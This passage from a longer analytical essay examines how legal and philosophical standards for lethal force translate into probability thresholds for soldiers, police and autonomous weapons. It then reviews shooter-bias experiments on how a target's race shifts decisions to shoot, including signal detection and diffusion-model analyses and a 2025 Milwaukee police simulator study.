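That argument is sound within its limits, and it makes the base rate legally as well as statistically relevant. It also gives buyers an awkward incentive to choose cheap cameras, because they are then accountable for less information. Article 57 partly offsets this incentive by requiring attackers to choose weapons and methods with the aim of minimising civilian harm.

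All of these rules need people to apply them and count the mistakes. Rose and Allam's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reported that US forces had killed hundreds of noncombatants since the Pentagon gutted its civilian-protection programme, and that a partial restoration was possible. The Pentagon acknowledged 153 civilian deaths from its operations in 2025, excluding strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Unless someone investigates such deaths, nobody learns how often the people struck were misidentified, and a threshold can stay wrong for years.

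### When police may shoot

Unlike soldiers at war, police may not shoot people who pose no danger at that moment, and the same rule applies to a sentry gun at a peacetime border. The United Nations' Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms (1990) allow officers to fire at people chiefly to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when less extreme means would not be enough. Officers may intentionally shoot to kill only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life.

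The US Supreme Court held in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) that an officer may not shoot a fleeing suspect without probable cause to believe that the suspect threatens serious harm to the officer or others. In that case, an officer had shot an unarmed fifteen-year-old who was climbing a fence. Since *Graham v. Connor* (1989), courts have generally judged police force by whether a reasonable officer on the scene would have used the same force.

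The three usual requirements bear on different parts of the cost formula:

- Imminence narrows what counts as a signal. California law, for example, defines an imminent threat by a person's present ability, opportunity and apparent intent to cause death or serious injury at once. A gun detector measures ability at best.
- Necessity lowers the cost of a miss, because holding fire is less dangerous when a locked door, a warning or a retreat would also protect people.
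- Proportionality limits the force to what the threatened harm can justify. A shoplifter who is certain to escape still isn't a reason to shoot.

Under European human rights law, a state can be responsible for a mistaken killing even when the soldiers who fired acted in good faith. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights considered the killing of three members of the Irish Republican Army in Gibraltar. British soldiers shot them believing they were about to detonate a car bomb, but the three were unarmed and had no detonator. The court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed what their superiors had told them, but it found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life, partly because the planners had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. A person who sets a machine's threshold is in much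 the same position as those planners.

### Whether the words imply a number

Only two of these standards translate directly into probabilities. The "any doubt" standard, read literally, requires 100% certainty. A preponderance of the evidence means a probability above 50%, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 1.

For the others, we can use the estimates of judges who apply them. In 1982, C. M. A. McCauliff asked US federal judges what probability they attached to several legal phrases. The table gives the approximate averages and the cost ratio that would make each probability the best threshold.

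| Standard | Judges' average | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | 31% | 0.4 |
| Probable cause | 45% | 0.8 |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 55% | 1.2 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 90% | 9 |

On these figures, an officer who shoots with no more than probable cause treats failing to stop an attacker as slightly worse than shooting a harmless person. A juror who convicts only when sure beyond reasonable doubt treats a wrongful conviction as nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. The Supreme Court would reject this calculation, since it held in *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003) that probable cause is "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages".

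Military standards are no more exact, and none of the following has an official percentage. Schmitt's Articles of War post lists "reasonable certainty" from a US card of rules for troops in Iraq, "substantial doubt" from the British manual, and "near certainty" for US counterterrorism strikes.

Armies may still use numbers. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, citing six intelligence officers, described a system called Lavender that rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants. According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found about 90% of them correct and then approved wide use of the list, which at one point held 37,000 names. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

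Even if the report is right, the 90% figure is an average over everyone on the list, so it doesn't give the minimum probability for a strike. People just above the cut-off might have been only 60% likely to be militants, while near-certain cases raised the average. The average also doesn't show how far an army lowered its threshold to get a longer list. A standard for each strike would have to apply even to the person on the list least likely to be a militant.

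### Killing someone who is probably a combatant

Philosophers disagree about whether to use the cost formula to decide such cases at all. In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque (2012) argues against what he calls the Balancing Approach, under which the certainty a soldier needs and the risk a soldier must accept both vary with military and humanitarian stakes.

1. Killing a person is morally worse than letting a person die, and killing civilians intentionally is worse than killing them unintentionally.
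2. The Balancing Approach ignores both differences.
3. It would therefore permit soldiers, in many situations, to intentionally kill people who are probably, or even almost certainly, civilians.
4. No acceptable rule permits that.

If letting a bomber escape would lead to 20 deaths and shooting the wrong man would kill one person, the formula gives a minimum probability of 1/21, or about 5%, that the man is a bomber. By that standard, a soldier would be right to shoot a man who is 95% likely to be a civilian.

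Under Haque's alternative, a soldier must at minimum reasonably believe that a person is a combatant before intentionally killing them, however high the stakes. Above this minimum, the required certainty rises with how serious an error would be, and killing counts for more than letting die. Except in rare cases, a targeted killing of someone who poses no immediate threat requires conclusive reason to believe that the person is a combatant. Soldiers must also accept as much risk as they need to reach the required certainty, and must take further precautions unless these would add substantially more risk for them than they would remove for civilians. If they can't or won't do this, they must hold fire. In his later Just Security article, Haque describes the minimum as "a clear preponderance of reliable evidence".

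*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) accepts a floor but sets it at a preponderance of the evidence, partly because a test based on beliefs raises conceptual and practical problems. That change suits machines, which have evidence but nothing that clearly counts as a belief. The article also argues that giving extra weight to killing above the floor counts the same consideration twice. Apart from that objection, it gives the difference between killing and letting die little weight where combatants owe special duties to one another. A soldier who holds fire may be letting a comrade die, and a comrade has a stronger claim to protection than a stranger.

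*In Dubious Battle* (2018), by the philosopher Seth Lazar, rejects floors and thresholds of this kind. It compares two ways to apply moral rules about killing when the facts are uncertain. One requires a fixed level of confidence, like the criminal standard of proof, and the other builds the moral rules into the costs and then minimises expected cost. Lazar argues that the first faces insurmountable problems and that there are no good reasons to reject the second. His approach keeps the moral difference between killing and letting die by assigning a larger cost to a false alarm.

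In his work on risky killing, Lazar argues that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely the killer thought it was that the person was innocent. Someone who shoots despite a 40% chance of innocence shows more disregard for the victim than someone who shoots despite a 1% chance, and leaves everyone else less secure. On this view, the cost of a false alarm, F, rises with the estimated probability of innocence. Suppose F rises linearly from the cost of a miss when innocence is very unlikely to twice that when innocence is certain. The minimum probability of a threat needed to justify force is then 59%, compared with 50% if F always equals the cost of a miss. Nobody has settled whose estimate counts when a machine fires, though the person who approved the threshold is the obvious candidate.

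Haque and Lazar would recommend similar settings for most purposes. They differ when a miss would be catastrophic and the evidence is weak. Haque's minimum probability then forbids firing, while Lazar's method allows it unless the cost assigned to killing an innocent person is very large. A designer can apply Haque's rule by requiring the evidence to meet both the likelihood ratio β and a minimum probability of 50%.

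### A machine with no life to defend

Soldiers and police get much of their leeway to use force from the danger to their own lives. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology at the New School, examines how this self-defence argument changes when the shooter is a police robot in his paper *"Hands Up, Don't Shoot!"* (2016).

1. An officer may use lethal force only against an imminent threat of death or serious injury to the officer or someone else.
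2. A robot cannot die or suffer an injury, so an attack on it only damages property.
3. An attack that endangers nobody but the robot therefore never justifies lethal force.
4. If a robot may use lethal force at all, it may do so only to protect people.

The cost of a miss should therefore count the loss of the machine only as property damage. Suppose that shooting a harmless person costs one life, and that an attacker whom an officer fails to stop kills the officer three times in ten and a bystander once in ten. A miss then costs 0.4 lives, and shooting reduces the expected loss of life only if the probability of a threat is above 71%. If a robot takes the officer's place, a miss costs 0.1 lives and the minimum probability rises to 91%. The attacker's death also has to be subtracted from the cost of a miss, because a hit kills a person too. If the attacker's life counts for even a tenth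 of an innocent one, shooting never reduces the expected loss in the robot example.

Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, defends such weapons by pointing out that they have no instinct for self-preservation. If a soldier pretended to surrender and then reached for a gun, he argues, a machine would almost certainly wait longer than a human before firing, and would learn more in the meantime. Waiting risks little when only the machine is in danger. But a machine waits only if its designers make it wait, and an army may prefer to protect an expensive turret.

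Third parties are the main difficulty in applying Asaro's conclusion widely. If the robot guards a school door and an attacker who gets past it would kill three people on average, the cost of a miss is 3 and the minimum probability falls to 25%, far below the figure for the human officer in the first example. Haque's floor would still hold it at about 50%. In Beirut in 1983, a truck bomber drove past US Marine sentries who had no rounds loaded and killed 241 American servicemen in the barracks behind them. If a turret had replaced the sentries, a miss would still have endangered the men asleep in the barracks.

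The argument still matters at a checkpoint with nobody behind it. Soldiers at checkpoints have often fired on cars that failed to stop, usually on the grounds that the car might carry a bomb that would kill them. If only a turret is there, the worst result of holding fire is a wrecked turret. Asaro's premise therefore removes the usual justification for shooting a driver who might be a civilian, though in armed conflict an enemy fighter would still be a lawful target.

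The harm from missing a threat depends on who is within the attacker's reach, which varies by location and hour. A school robot with a single threshold would be either too ready to shoot at night, when the building is empty, or too slow to shoot at noon, when students are there.

### Whether to put a number on certainty

The best argument for a stated number is consistency. McCauliff's judges disagreed about what the same phrases meant, and two officers may likewise disagree about what "reasonable certainty" requires. With a stated number, they would at least treat two people alike when the evidence against them is the same.

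A numerical threshold can also be reviewed. If an army requires a 95% probability that each target is a combatant, and later finds that only 70% of the people it struck were combatants, its estimates were wrong and need correcting. A rule of "reasonable certainty" gives an investigator much less to check. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz et al., 2021) reports that an analysis of over 2,000 incidents of civilian casualties traced the vast majority to human error. Many of the errors were misidentifications by forces that had legally reviewed every strike, so verbal standards and good intentions were evidently not enough to prevent them.

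Any threshold in an automated system already implies a ratio between the cost of a false alarm and the cost of a missed threat. If nobody states that ratio, the engineer who sets the threshold in software chooses it.

The objections are serious, and the most practical one concerns the probabilities themselves. A detector's confidence can differ from the true probability, and the data behind its score may come from companies that nobody in the chain of command can question. A 95% threshold gives little protection if nobody can vouch for that data. In Articles of War's *To Shoot, or Not to Shoot*, Kobi Leins and Helen Durham ask who is responsible for the accuracy of commercial satellite data and what happens if someone has tampered with it.

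Even with good data, an analyst must choose a reference class, the group of cases from which the base rate comes. Suppose a drone films a man on a road at night with a container that bomb-layers carry 20 times as often as other people do. If one adult man in 200 in the province lays bombs, the probability that this man does is about 9%. If the right comparison is with men who walk that particular road at night, and a third of them lay bombs, the probability is about 91%. Both calculations are correct for their class, so an analyst who wants to strike can choose the narrower class and one who fears a mistake can choose the wider one. Narrower classes are usually better in principle, but they contain fewer past cases from which to estimate the base rate.

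A rule that limits the chance of killing an innocent person can give conflicting results when it is applied to more than one shot. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith imagine skiers who are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and who can be stopped only by shooting them. If a rule permits shooting a skier whose chance of being innocent is below 5%, and two skiers each have an independent 4% chance, the rule permits each shot. But the chance that at least one of the two is innocent is 7.8%, so the same rule forbids shooting both.

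Expected costs avoid the puzzle because they add up, but the totals can be large. A soldier may face such a decision a few times in a career, while a machine may face it thousands of times. Over 10,000 strikes, each exactly 95% certain, about 500 would hit the wrong person. If 10% of the 37,000 names on the reported Lavender list were wrong, that would be 3,700 people. Whoever approves such a system knows roughly how many mistaken deaths to expect, so they can't call each one unforeseeable. A machine's errors also tend to repeat, so a classifier that mistakes one kind of farm tool for a rifle will do so wherever farmers use it.

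These objections count against relying on a number alone, but they don't favour a verbal standard. A verbal standard has the same problems with bad data, choice of reference class and repetition, and makes none of them visible. A sensible rule would set both a minimum probability and a limit on total errors, and require operators to stop when they reach that limit.

### Letting the people at risk decide

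If neither law nor philosophy fixes the ratio, someone has to choose it. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, propose making this choice through deliberation in a forum that includes armed forces, civilian populations and humanitarian organisations. Their method first rates a weapon's risk by the severity and likelihood of harm, then weighs that risk against the values of the community concerned.

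For the weighing they borrow a formula from the legal theorist Robert Alexy:

W = (I × Wx) / (C × Wy)

I is how far the weapon interferes with a principle such as the protection of civilians, C is the importance of the competing interest, such as national security, and Wx and Wy are the weights the community gives the two in the abstract. A high W favours protecting civilians. If the weights are equal, I is 16 and C is 4, then W is 4. W is close to a cost ratio. Blanchard and colleagues decline to fill in any values, because there is no consensus on the risk of these weapons and people may see the numbers as arbitrary.

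They are right that a few academics shouldn't choose the values, but a threshold can't be set without values. Their risk matrix is also too coarse. Its lowest likelihood band runs from 0 to 20%, so a weapon with a 15% chance of causing major harm would rate as low risk. The false-alarm rates that determine whether a detector does more good than harm, between one in a thousand and one in many millions, would all fall into that band. They do, however, usefully suggest treating a low probability as higher when it rests on poor knowledge.

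Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that the community is hard to define for a weapon that crosses borders. The civilians who would bear most of the false alarms often live under the other side's government, and an army has little reason to give them a vote.

A school district has a much easier task, because pupils, parents, teachers and police can meet in one room. Without discussing cost ratios, they could decide how many times they would accept armed officers confronting a harmless pupil to find one more real gun. If the answer is 20, the minimum probability of a real gun for calling the police is 1 in 21, or about 5%, and the district can check its alarms against that figure every year.

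## How a target's race shifts decisions in shooter experiments

One argument for giving a machine a stated threshold is that it would treat two people alike when the evidence against them is the same. For more than twenty years, psychologists have tested whether people do this, mostly with a video game. The death of Amadou Diallo, an unarmed West African immigrant, in New York in February 1999 prompted the work. Four plain-clothes police officers ordered him not to move, he reached into his trouser pocket, and they fired 41 shots. Nobody can tell from one case whether the officers would have hesitated if Diallo had been White. In a game, researchers can give the same person the same choice dozens of times and vary the race of the man on the screen.

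### The game and its points

For *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), Correll, Park and colleagues photographed 20 young men, ten Black and ten White, and pasted them onto photographs of parks, train stations, pavements and other ordinary places. Each man appears in the game four times, twice with a gun (a silver revolver or a black pistol) and twice with a harmless object (a silver can, a silver camera, a black phone or a black wallet). The 80 pictures include 20 of each combination of race and object type, so a man's race doesn't help a player predict whether he is armed.

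On each turn the player sees between one and four empty scenes, each for half a second to a second, and then a man appears in the last one. The player presses "shoot" if he holds a gun and "don't shoot" if he doesn't. The time limit is 850 milliseconds in most versions and 630 milliseconds in the harder one. The points are:

- hit: +10
- correct rejection: +5
- false alarm: −20
- miss: −40

Participants also lose points if they miss the time limit. Correll and colleagues meant the scoring to be a weak imitation of an officer's situation, in which shooting an innocent man is terrible but failing to stop an armed one may be fatal.

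Under this scoring, a false alarm is 25 points worse than a correct rejection and a miss is 50 points worse than a hit. The cost ratio is therefore 0.5, and a player should shoot whenever the probability of a gun exceeds one third, which is close to the probability that McCauliff's judges attached to reasonable suspicion. Since half the men are armed, the likelihood-ratio threshold β is also 0.5, and the best criterion is ln 0.5 / d′, or −0.69 / d′. This is negative, which means players score best by leaning toward "shoot", whatever the man's race. For a player with a d′ of 2.5, the best criterion is −0.28.

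### A lower criterion for Black targets

In the second of their four experiments, Correll and colleagues used the 630-millisecond limit to force more errors and paid students a cent per point. They analysed the results of 39 students, nearly all White. On average, the students failed to shoot 2.46 of every 20 armed White men and 1.48 of every 20 armed Black men. They shot 2.40 of every 20 unarmed White men and 3.29 of every 20 unarmed Black men.

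The students were equally good at telling guns from other objects for both races, with a d′ of 2.47 for White targets and 2.48 for Black targets. Their criterion was lower for Black targets, at −0.24 compared with 0.03 for White targets. In terms of β, the students acted as if the odds of a gun were nearly twice as high for a Black man as for a White man, although targets of both races were armed equally often in the game.

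The criterion for Black targets was closer to the best value of −0.28. Ignoring time-outs, the error rates give about 3.6 points per Black target and 2.9 per White target, so by the game's scoring the students did better against Black men and were too cautious with White men. The gap was still a bias, because the best criterion is the same for both groups, and it meant that the students shot 16% of unarmed Black men and 12% of unarmed White men. They could have closed the gap by lowering the criterion for White targets, which would have earned more points, or by raising it for Black targets, which would have spared more unarmed men. The choice depends on whether one accepts the game's point values.

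Correll and colleagues left six pictures out of the main analysis because students made so many errors on them. More than 90% of the students shot one unarmed Black man, and another man had a stripe on his shorts that looked like a gun. When all six pictures were included, the difference in mistaken shootings was no longer statistically significant, but the difference in criterion was significant.

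With the longer limit, errors fell to about 4% and the bias appeared mainly in speed. Students in the first experiment shot armed Black men 10 milliseconds faster than armed White men, and took 11 milliseconds longer to clear unarmed Black men than unarmed White men. The criterion gap remained but was only 0.08.

The researchers ran two more experiments to find the source of the bias. Among 45 students, those who thought American culture stereotypes Black people as dangerous had a larger bias in speed (a correlation of 0.37), while the students' own reported prejudice made no reliable difference. The researchers then recruited 25 Black and 21 White adults in Denver's bus stations, malls and food courts, and found about the same bias in both groups. They concluded that knowing a stereotype may be enough to produce the bias, even in people who reject the stereotype. However, with samples this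 small, they could easily have missed a moderate difference between Black and White players, and the correlation has not replicated well since.

### Police officers and civilians

To see whether police respond as students do, Correll, Park and colleagues (2007), in *Across the Thin Blue Line*, gave a 100-picture version of the game to 124 Denver officers, 127 civilians from the same districts, and 113 officers from 14 states who were attending a training seminar. A second experiment used the shorter limit with 31 Denver officers and 45 civilians. The table compares the results with those of the 2002 students. Its last column gives the criterion that would have earned each group the most points at its average d′.

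| Players | Time limit | d′ (White / Black targets) | c, White targets | c, Black targets | Best c for points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 2002 | 630 ms | 2.47 / 2.48 | 0.03 | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Denver civilians | 850 ms | 3.24 / 3.12 | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.22 |
| Denver officers | 850 ms | 3.50 / 3.54 | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.20 |
| Officers from 14 states | 850 ms | 3.43 / 3.42 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.20 |
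| Denver civilians | 630 ms | 1.47 / 1.39 | −0.19 | −0.30 | −0.48 |
| Denver officers | 630 ms | 2.17 / 2.39 | −0.12 | −0.07 | −0.30 |

Officers distinguished guns from other objects better than civilians did in both experiments, and their criterion for shooting depended less on the target's race. The racial difference in criterion was significant among civilians both times, borderline among Denver officers in the first experiment, and absent among the officers from 14 states.

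Correll and colleagues concluded that training helps officers control their final decision. The evidence for a difference between officers and civilians is weaker than the evidence for bias among civilians, because the test of whether the gap varied across the three groups was not significant in the first experiment (p = 0.16) and was borderline in the second (p = 0.059). Every group in the table was also more reluctant to shoot than the game's scoring warranted, so the officers' nearly neutral criterion was even-handed but not the best one for the game.

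Reaction times, however, showed racial bias in both officers and civilians. Both groups shot armed Black men about 10 milliseconds faster than armed White men, and took about 15 milliseconds longer to decide not to shoot unarmed Black men than unarmed White men. The size of this bias didn't differ reliably between the two groups.

The researchers tested whether practice could explain the officers' results by having 58 students play two rounds on each of two days, 48 hours apart. The criterion gap disappeared in the second round on the first day, returned at the start of the second day, then disappeared again. The bias in speed did not change. A quarter of an hour of practice removed the bias in decisions only briefly. Denver recruits spend 72 hours in weapons training, which may have more lasting effects, but the experiment didn't test that.

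In 2015 Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin combined 42 studies of this kind in a meta-analysis. On average, players were faster to shoot armed Black targets than armed White ones (by 0.13 standard deviations), slower to decide not to shoot unarmed Black targets (0.11), and had a lower criterion for shooting Black targets (0.19). The 95% confidence interval for the criterion ran from 0.01 to 0.37, so the true average could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. Results varied partly by location. In US states with permissive gun laws, players were more likely to shoot unarmed Black targets than unarmed White ones and had a lower criterion for Black targets. Stereotypes and personal beliefs had only very small correlations with the bias, which weakens the explanation that Correll and colleagues drew from their study of 45 students.

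### When race changes what people can tell apart

Not every study finds equal sensitivity for Black and White targets. In *Targets of discrimination*, Greenwald, Oakes and Hoffman (2003) asked 106 students to play a plain-clothes officer in a simulation with three kinds of people. Criminals and fellow officers carried guns, and citizens carried a camera, a beer bottle or a flashlight. Players had 800 or 900 milliseconds to shoot a criminal, send a safety signal to an officer, or leave a citizen alone. Everyone wore ordinary clothes, and players could tell officers from criminals only by race. In half the rounds the criminals were White and the officers Black, and in the other half the roles were reversed.

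Players found it harder to tell guns from harmless objects when a Black person held them, an effect of 0.31 standard deviations. They were also more inclined to treat an object in a Black person's hand as a gun, an effect of 0.27 standard deviations. Both effects led them to shoot more unarmed Black citizens.

Using the same criterion for everybody equalises the error rates if only the criterion differs with the target's race, but no single criterion can do so if sensitivity differs. In that case, someone has to make the objects easier to recognise.

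The design of the Greenwald game may explain some of the disagreement with Correll and colleagues. Its players had to notice race to choose between shooting and signalling, while players in the Correll game could ignore the man and look only at his hand. But Greenwald's players had to do this for Black and White figures alike, so it doesn't obviously explain why guns were harder to recognise in Black hands. Later results are mixed. The Denver civilians in the 850-millisecond game were slightly better at recognising guns held by White men, and Germans have done better when the man with the object looked Arab. Differences in sensitivity may therefore depend heavily on which pictures and players a study uses.

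### Arab targets in Germany

Most shooter studies come from the United States, where the stereotype being studied concerns Black men. In *Shooter biases and stereotypes among police and civilians*, Stelter, Essien and colleagues (2023) adapted the game for Germany by giving some of the men darker skin and the heads of Arab men. In their first study, 230 students at a Hamburg police academy, many of whom had already worked as officers, and 100 civilians played with the 630-millisecond limit. The researchers had preregistered their prediction that the police would be biased.

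Neither group showed bias in speed, errors or criterion. The criterion was −0.14 for White targets and −0.16 for Arab targets. Sensitivity (d′) was higher for Arab targets, at 2.15, than for White targets, at 1.97. Participants openly associated Muslim men with danger more than they did German men, but these attitudes did not carry over into the game.

In a second study with 290 new participants, the researchers lengthened the limit to 850 milliseconds and used only pictures of men who looked clearly Arab or clearly White. Police and civilians now both showed bias in speed, errors and criterion. A third study, with 191 civilians online, found the same. The effects came mostly from trials with armed men. Participants shot armed Arab men faster than armed White men and missed them less often.

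The time limit may not explain the difference, though it is the most obvious explanation, because the short limit had produced the largest gap among the 2002 students. The first German study also used less typical faces, and a programming error gave each player different proportions of armed and Arab targets. Because several things changed at once, we can't tell which one brought out the bias. The effect seems to be real in Germany too, but sensitive to details of the game that have nothing to do with policing.

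Stelter, Essien and colleagues (2026), in *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups*, then tested 208 working officers and 237 civilians with the longer limit. The criterion was lower for Arab targets than for White ones by 0.07 among officers and 0.06 among civilians, compared with 0.27 among the 2002 students. The criterion was close to zero for Arab targets and above zero for White ones. As in 2002, players were nearer the criterion that the points reward when the target belonged to the stereotyped group, and their extra caution benefited White men. The clear differences were again in how players treated armed men, and they were not reliably more likely to shoot unarmed Arabs than unarmed White men.

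### Where race enters the decision

Signal detection theory uses only the button the player pressed, not how long the decision took, so it can't separate two sources of bias that both lower the criterion. A player may lean toward shooting before seeing the object, or may start neutral and then treat a phone as weaker evidence against a gun when a Black man is holding it.

Psychologists separate the two with the drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as the gradual accumulation of noisy evidence. The evidence starts somewhere between two boundaries, one for "shoot" and one for "don't shoot", and wanders until it reaches one of them. Henrich and Klauer (2026), in *Modeling truncated and censored data with the diffusion model in Stan*, describe its four basic parameters:

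- the boundary separation, a, which is larger when the player is more careful
- the relative starting point, w, which is 0.5 for a neutral player and higher for one who already leans toward shooting
- the drift rate, v, which is the average speed and direction of the evidence, positive toward "shoot"
- the non-decision time, t₀, which covers seeing the picture and pressing the button

The probability of shooting is

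P(shoot) = (1 − e^(−2vaw)) / (1 − e^(−2va))

Suppose that the boundary separation a is 1 and the drift rate is 2 for a gun and −2 for a harmless object. A neutral player then shoots 88% of armed men and 12% of unarmed ones. Moving the starting point from 0.5 to 0.58 raises these figures to 92% and 17%, and so does leaving it at 0.5 and adding 0.42 to both drift rates. Both changes give a d′ of about 2.35 and a c of about −0.22, so they look identical in a signal detection analysis.

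Decision times help distinguish a player who starts out closer to shooting from one whose evidence is skewed toward shooting. The first gathers evidence for an average of 165 milliseconds before mistakenly shooting an unarmed man and 212 milliseconds before correctly deciding not to shoot. The second takes about 209 milliseconds in both cases. By fitting choices and times together, researchers can estimate which kind of player produced the data.

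In *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* (2018), Timothy Pleskac, Joseph Cesario and David Johnson fitted the model to several shooter experiments. They concluded that race mainly affected the drift rate, meaning that players gathered evidence as if race were part of it. If that is right, telling people to begin with an open mind would not help much, because the bias enters while they are looking.

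The conclusion depends on the model reasonably describing what players do, which is in some doubt. Henrich and Klauer reanalysed two of these datasets, in which players ran out of time on 3% and 10% of turns. They fitted one version of the model that used the number of late responses and another that ignored it. If a diffusion process had produced the data, the two versions should have given similar estimates, as they did with simulated data. Instead the estimates differed substantially, even where only 3% of responses were late, and Henrich and Klauer inferred that the data violate the model's assumptions. Race may still act through the drift rate, but the estimates deserve less confidence than their narrow margins of error suggest.

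### Does the game say anything about policing?

Cesario, a psychologist at Michigan State University, is also the best-known critic of using shooter experiments to explain police shootings. He set out his argument in a 2022 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*.

1. Experiments leave out information that real decision-makers have, such as what a suspect has just said and done.
2. They leave out other influences on the outcome, such as crime rates, training and police policy.
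3. They present both groups as behaving identically, which may not be true of the people whom officers meet.
4. The size of a bias in the laboratory therefore can't tell us how much of a real-world disparity it causes.

Cesario accepts the laboratory effect but disputes what follows from it. In *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* (2018), Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac agree that untrained people shoot more unarmed Black men than unarmed White men under some conditions. Pleskac and his co-authors list several limits on their own 2018 work: nobody was in danger, a gun is only one part of the threat officers assess, and officers have no "don't shoot" button.

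Shooter experiments have to hold everything else equal to find out whether race matters by itself. They are good evidence that people can require less proof before shooting members of one group than another, but poor evidence of how many people police shoot because of race. A strong enough additional cue could overwhelm the effect, and a dispatcher's description or a dangerous neighbourhood can shift the threshold for shooting on its own.

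A second objection is that measures of bias often disagree. The officers from 14 states were biased in speed but had no gap in criterion. Greenwald and colleagues gave up on relating individual scores to prejudice because each person's scores were too inconsistent. Some of this inconsistency comes from the small number of pictures. A player in the 2026 German study saw about 20 of each kind, so one more mistake could change a score considerably. If all the officers had the same underlying gap and erred on 3% to 10% of pictures, chance alone would make their measured gaps vary with a standard deviation of about 0.25 to 0.37. The observed standard deviation was 0.27, within that range.

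Noise in individual officers' scores would produce a bell curve anyway, so the rough bell curve in Stelter and colleagues' data can't establish their conclusion that bias isn't confined to a few officers. The average score is much more reliable, because the noise largely cancels out across 208 officers. The game can be used to compare groups, but it would be a bad way to choose which officers should carry a gun or review a machine's alarms.

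### Officers who hesitated with Black suspects

Researchers at Washington State University tried to make the test more realistic by projecting filmed encounters and giving participants modified handguns. A summary from the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, describes three early experiments with 36 police officers, 72 civilians and 6 military participants. All three groups took longer to shoot Black suspects than White or Hispanic ones. When they shot someone unarmed, the victim was more likely to be White.

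James, James and Vila (2016), in *The Reverse Racism Effect*, repeated the test with 80 patrol officers. The officers were slower to shoot armed Black suspects than armed White ones and less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects, although they associated Black people with weapons in a separate test. In signal detection terms, their criterion was higher for Black suspects, the opposite of the usual result in the button-pressing game.

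According to The Washington Times (2016), the researchers think officers fear the social and legal consequences of shooting a Black person, and that this habit of caution persists in a simulator, where there are no such consequences. The criminologist David Klinger has interviewed more than 300 officers, and several told him they had held fire against Black suspects when the law might have allowed them to shoot. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure fear of consequences. Officers may also be more careful when they know researchers are recording them, and this effect may be stronger in a realistic simulator than in a game of split-second button presses.

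This kind of hesitation is also a bias. It protects unarmed Black people at some risk to the officer and leaves unarmed White people more likely to be shot by mistake.

### The 2025 Milwaukee study

Both Washington State results came from small samples of officers. *Modeling police officers' deadly force decisions in an immersive shooting simulator* (2025), by Pleskac, Cesario, Johnson and Glen Gagnon, tested 659 officers of the Milwaukee Police Department. The officers used a realistic handgun to respond to life-size videos, which averaged about 25 seconds, long enough for a suspect's manner to influence their decisions.

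With the department's help, Pleskac and colleagues wrote eight scenarios, including a traffic stop, a shoplifting and a domestic dispute. Each had one version with a calm suspect and one with an antagonistic suspect. In the night-time traffic stop, the driver either explains politely that he is getting his registration or curses the officer for making him late. He then reaches into the glove box and either takes out the registration or pulls out a gun and fires.

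Officers mistakenly shot unarmed Black suspects more often than unarmed White ones, but only when the suspects were calm. When they did shoot a calm, unarmed suspect, they fired an average of 2.4 shots at Black suspects and 1.6 at White ones. Race did not affect how often or how early officers put a hand on their gun. Race may have affected shooting only when suspects were calm because a calm man reaching into a bag is ambiguous, while cursing and shouting are strong cues that leave little room for race to influence the decision.

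The researchers fitted a version of the diffusion model adapted to a task where the only visible response is a shot. A decision not to shoot has no recorded response time, so the model treats that time as missing. The scenario and the suspect's behaviour changed the officers' starting point, which is their readiness to shoot before the object came into view. Race changed how they gathered evidence once they could see the object, as in the button-pressing game.

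This is the best evidence so far that the effect can persist among trained officers in a realistic setting, and it comes from researchers who had been sceptical of such claims. It still has several weaknesses.

Pleskac and colleagues had not expected the result. To check it, they simulated 100 repetitions of the experiment, and the same effect appeared in 81 of them. But the simulations assumed that the original estimate was correct, so they provide little evidence about whether it was a fluke.

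Another problem is the small number of actors. The race difference appeared only with calm suspects, who were played by eight Black and eight White actors, one of each in every scenario. If a couple of the Black actors happened to reach for their phones more abruptly, the results would look like an effect of race. The researchers say that differences in behaviour within particular scenarios may explain part of the race difference. Testing more officers would not solve this, because they would all watch the same 16 men.

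The model also fits worst for mistaken shots at unarmed people, the errors in which race made a difference. It tended to predict that officers would fire these shots more slowly than they did. Officers saw each scenario several times and could have learned what to expect, but the results were the same when the researchers looked only at the first viewing.

In *Pleskac, Cesario, Johnson, & Gagnon (2025) find Evidence of Racial Bias*, a Replication Index blog post that he wrote with ChatGPT, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack accepts the finding and puts the increase in mistaken shootings at about 1.5 times, with a plausible range from 1.0 to 2.0. He criticizes Johnson and Cesario for publishing two articles in 2019 that found no systematic bias against Black people in fatal police shootings, without mentioning the experiment, although the team had collected its data in 2017. Johnson and Cesario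 have since retracted one of the articles. Schimmack also objects that the 2025 paper doesn't discuss how its results conflict with those articles.

Schimmack goes too far in saying that the experiment directly undermines the 2019 conclusions. The 2019 articles analysed records of real deaths, and by Cesario's own argument a laboratory effect can't establish what happens in the field. But readers in 2019 would have wanted to know that the same researchers had experimental data on the question, and the unexplained delay in reporting the data makes it harder to judge their work as a whole. The criticism doesn't affect the quality of the experiment.

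In the Milwaukee study, differences between scenarios accounted for about 19% of the variation in whether officers fired, differences between suspects for 12%, and differences between officers for only 7%. An officer's threshold seems to depend more on the situation than on who the officer is.

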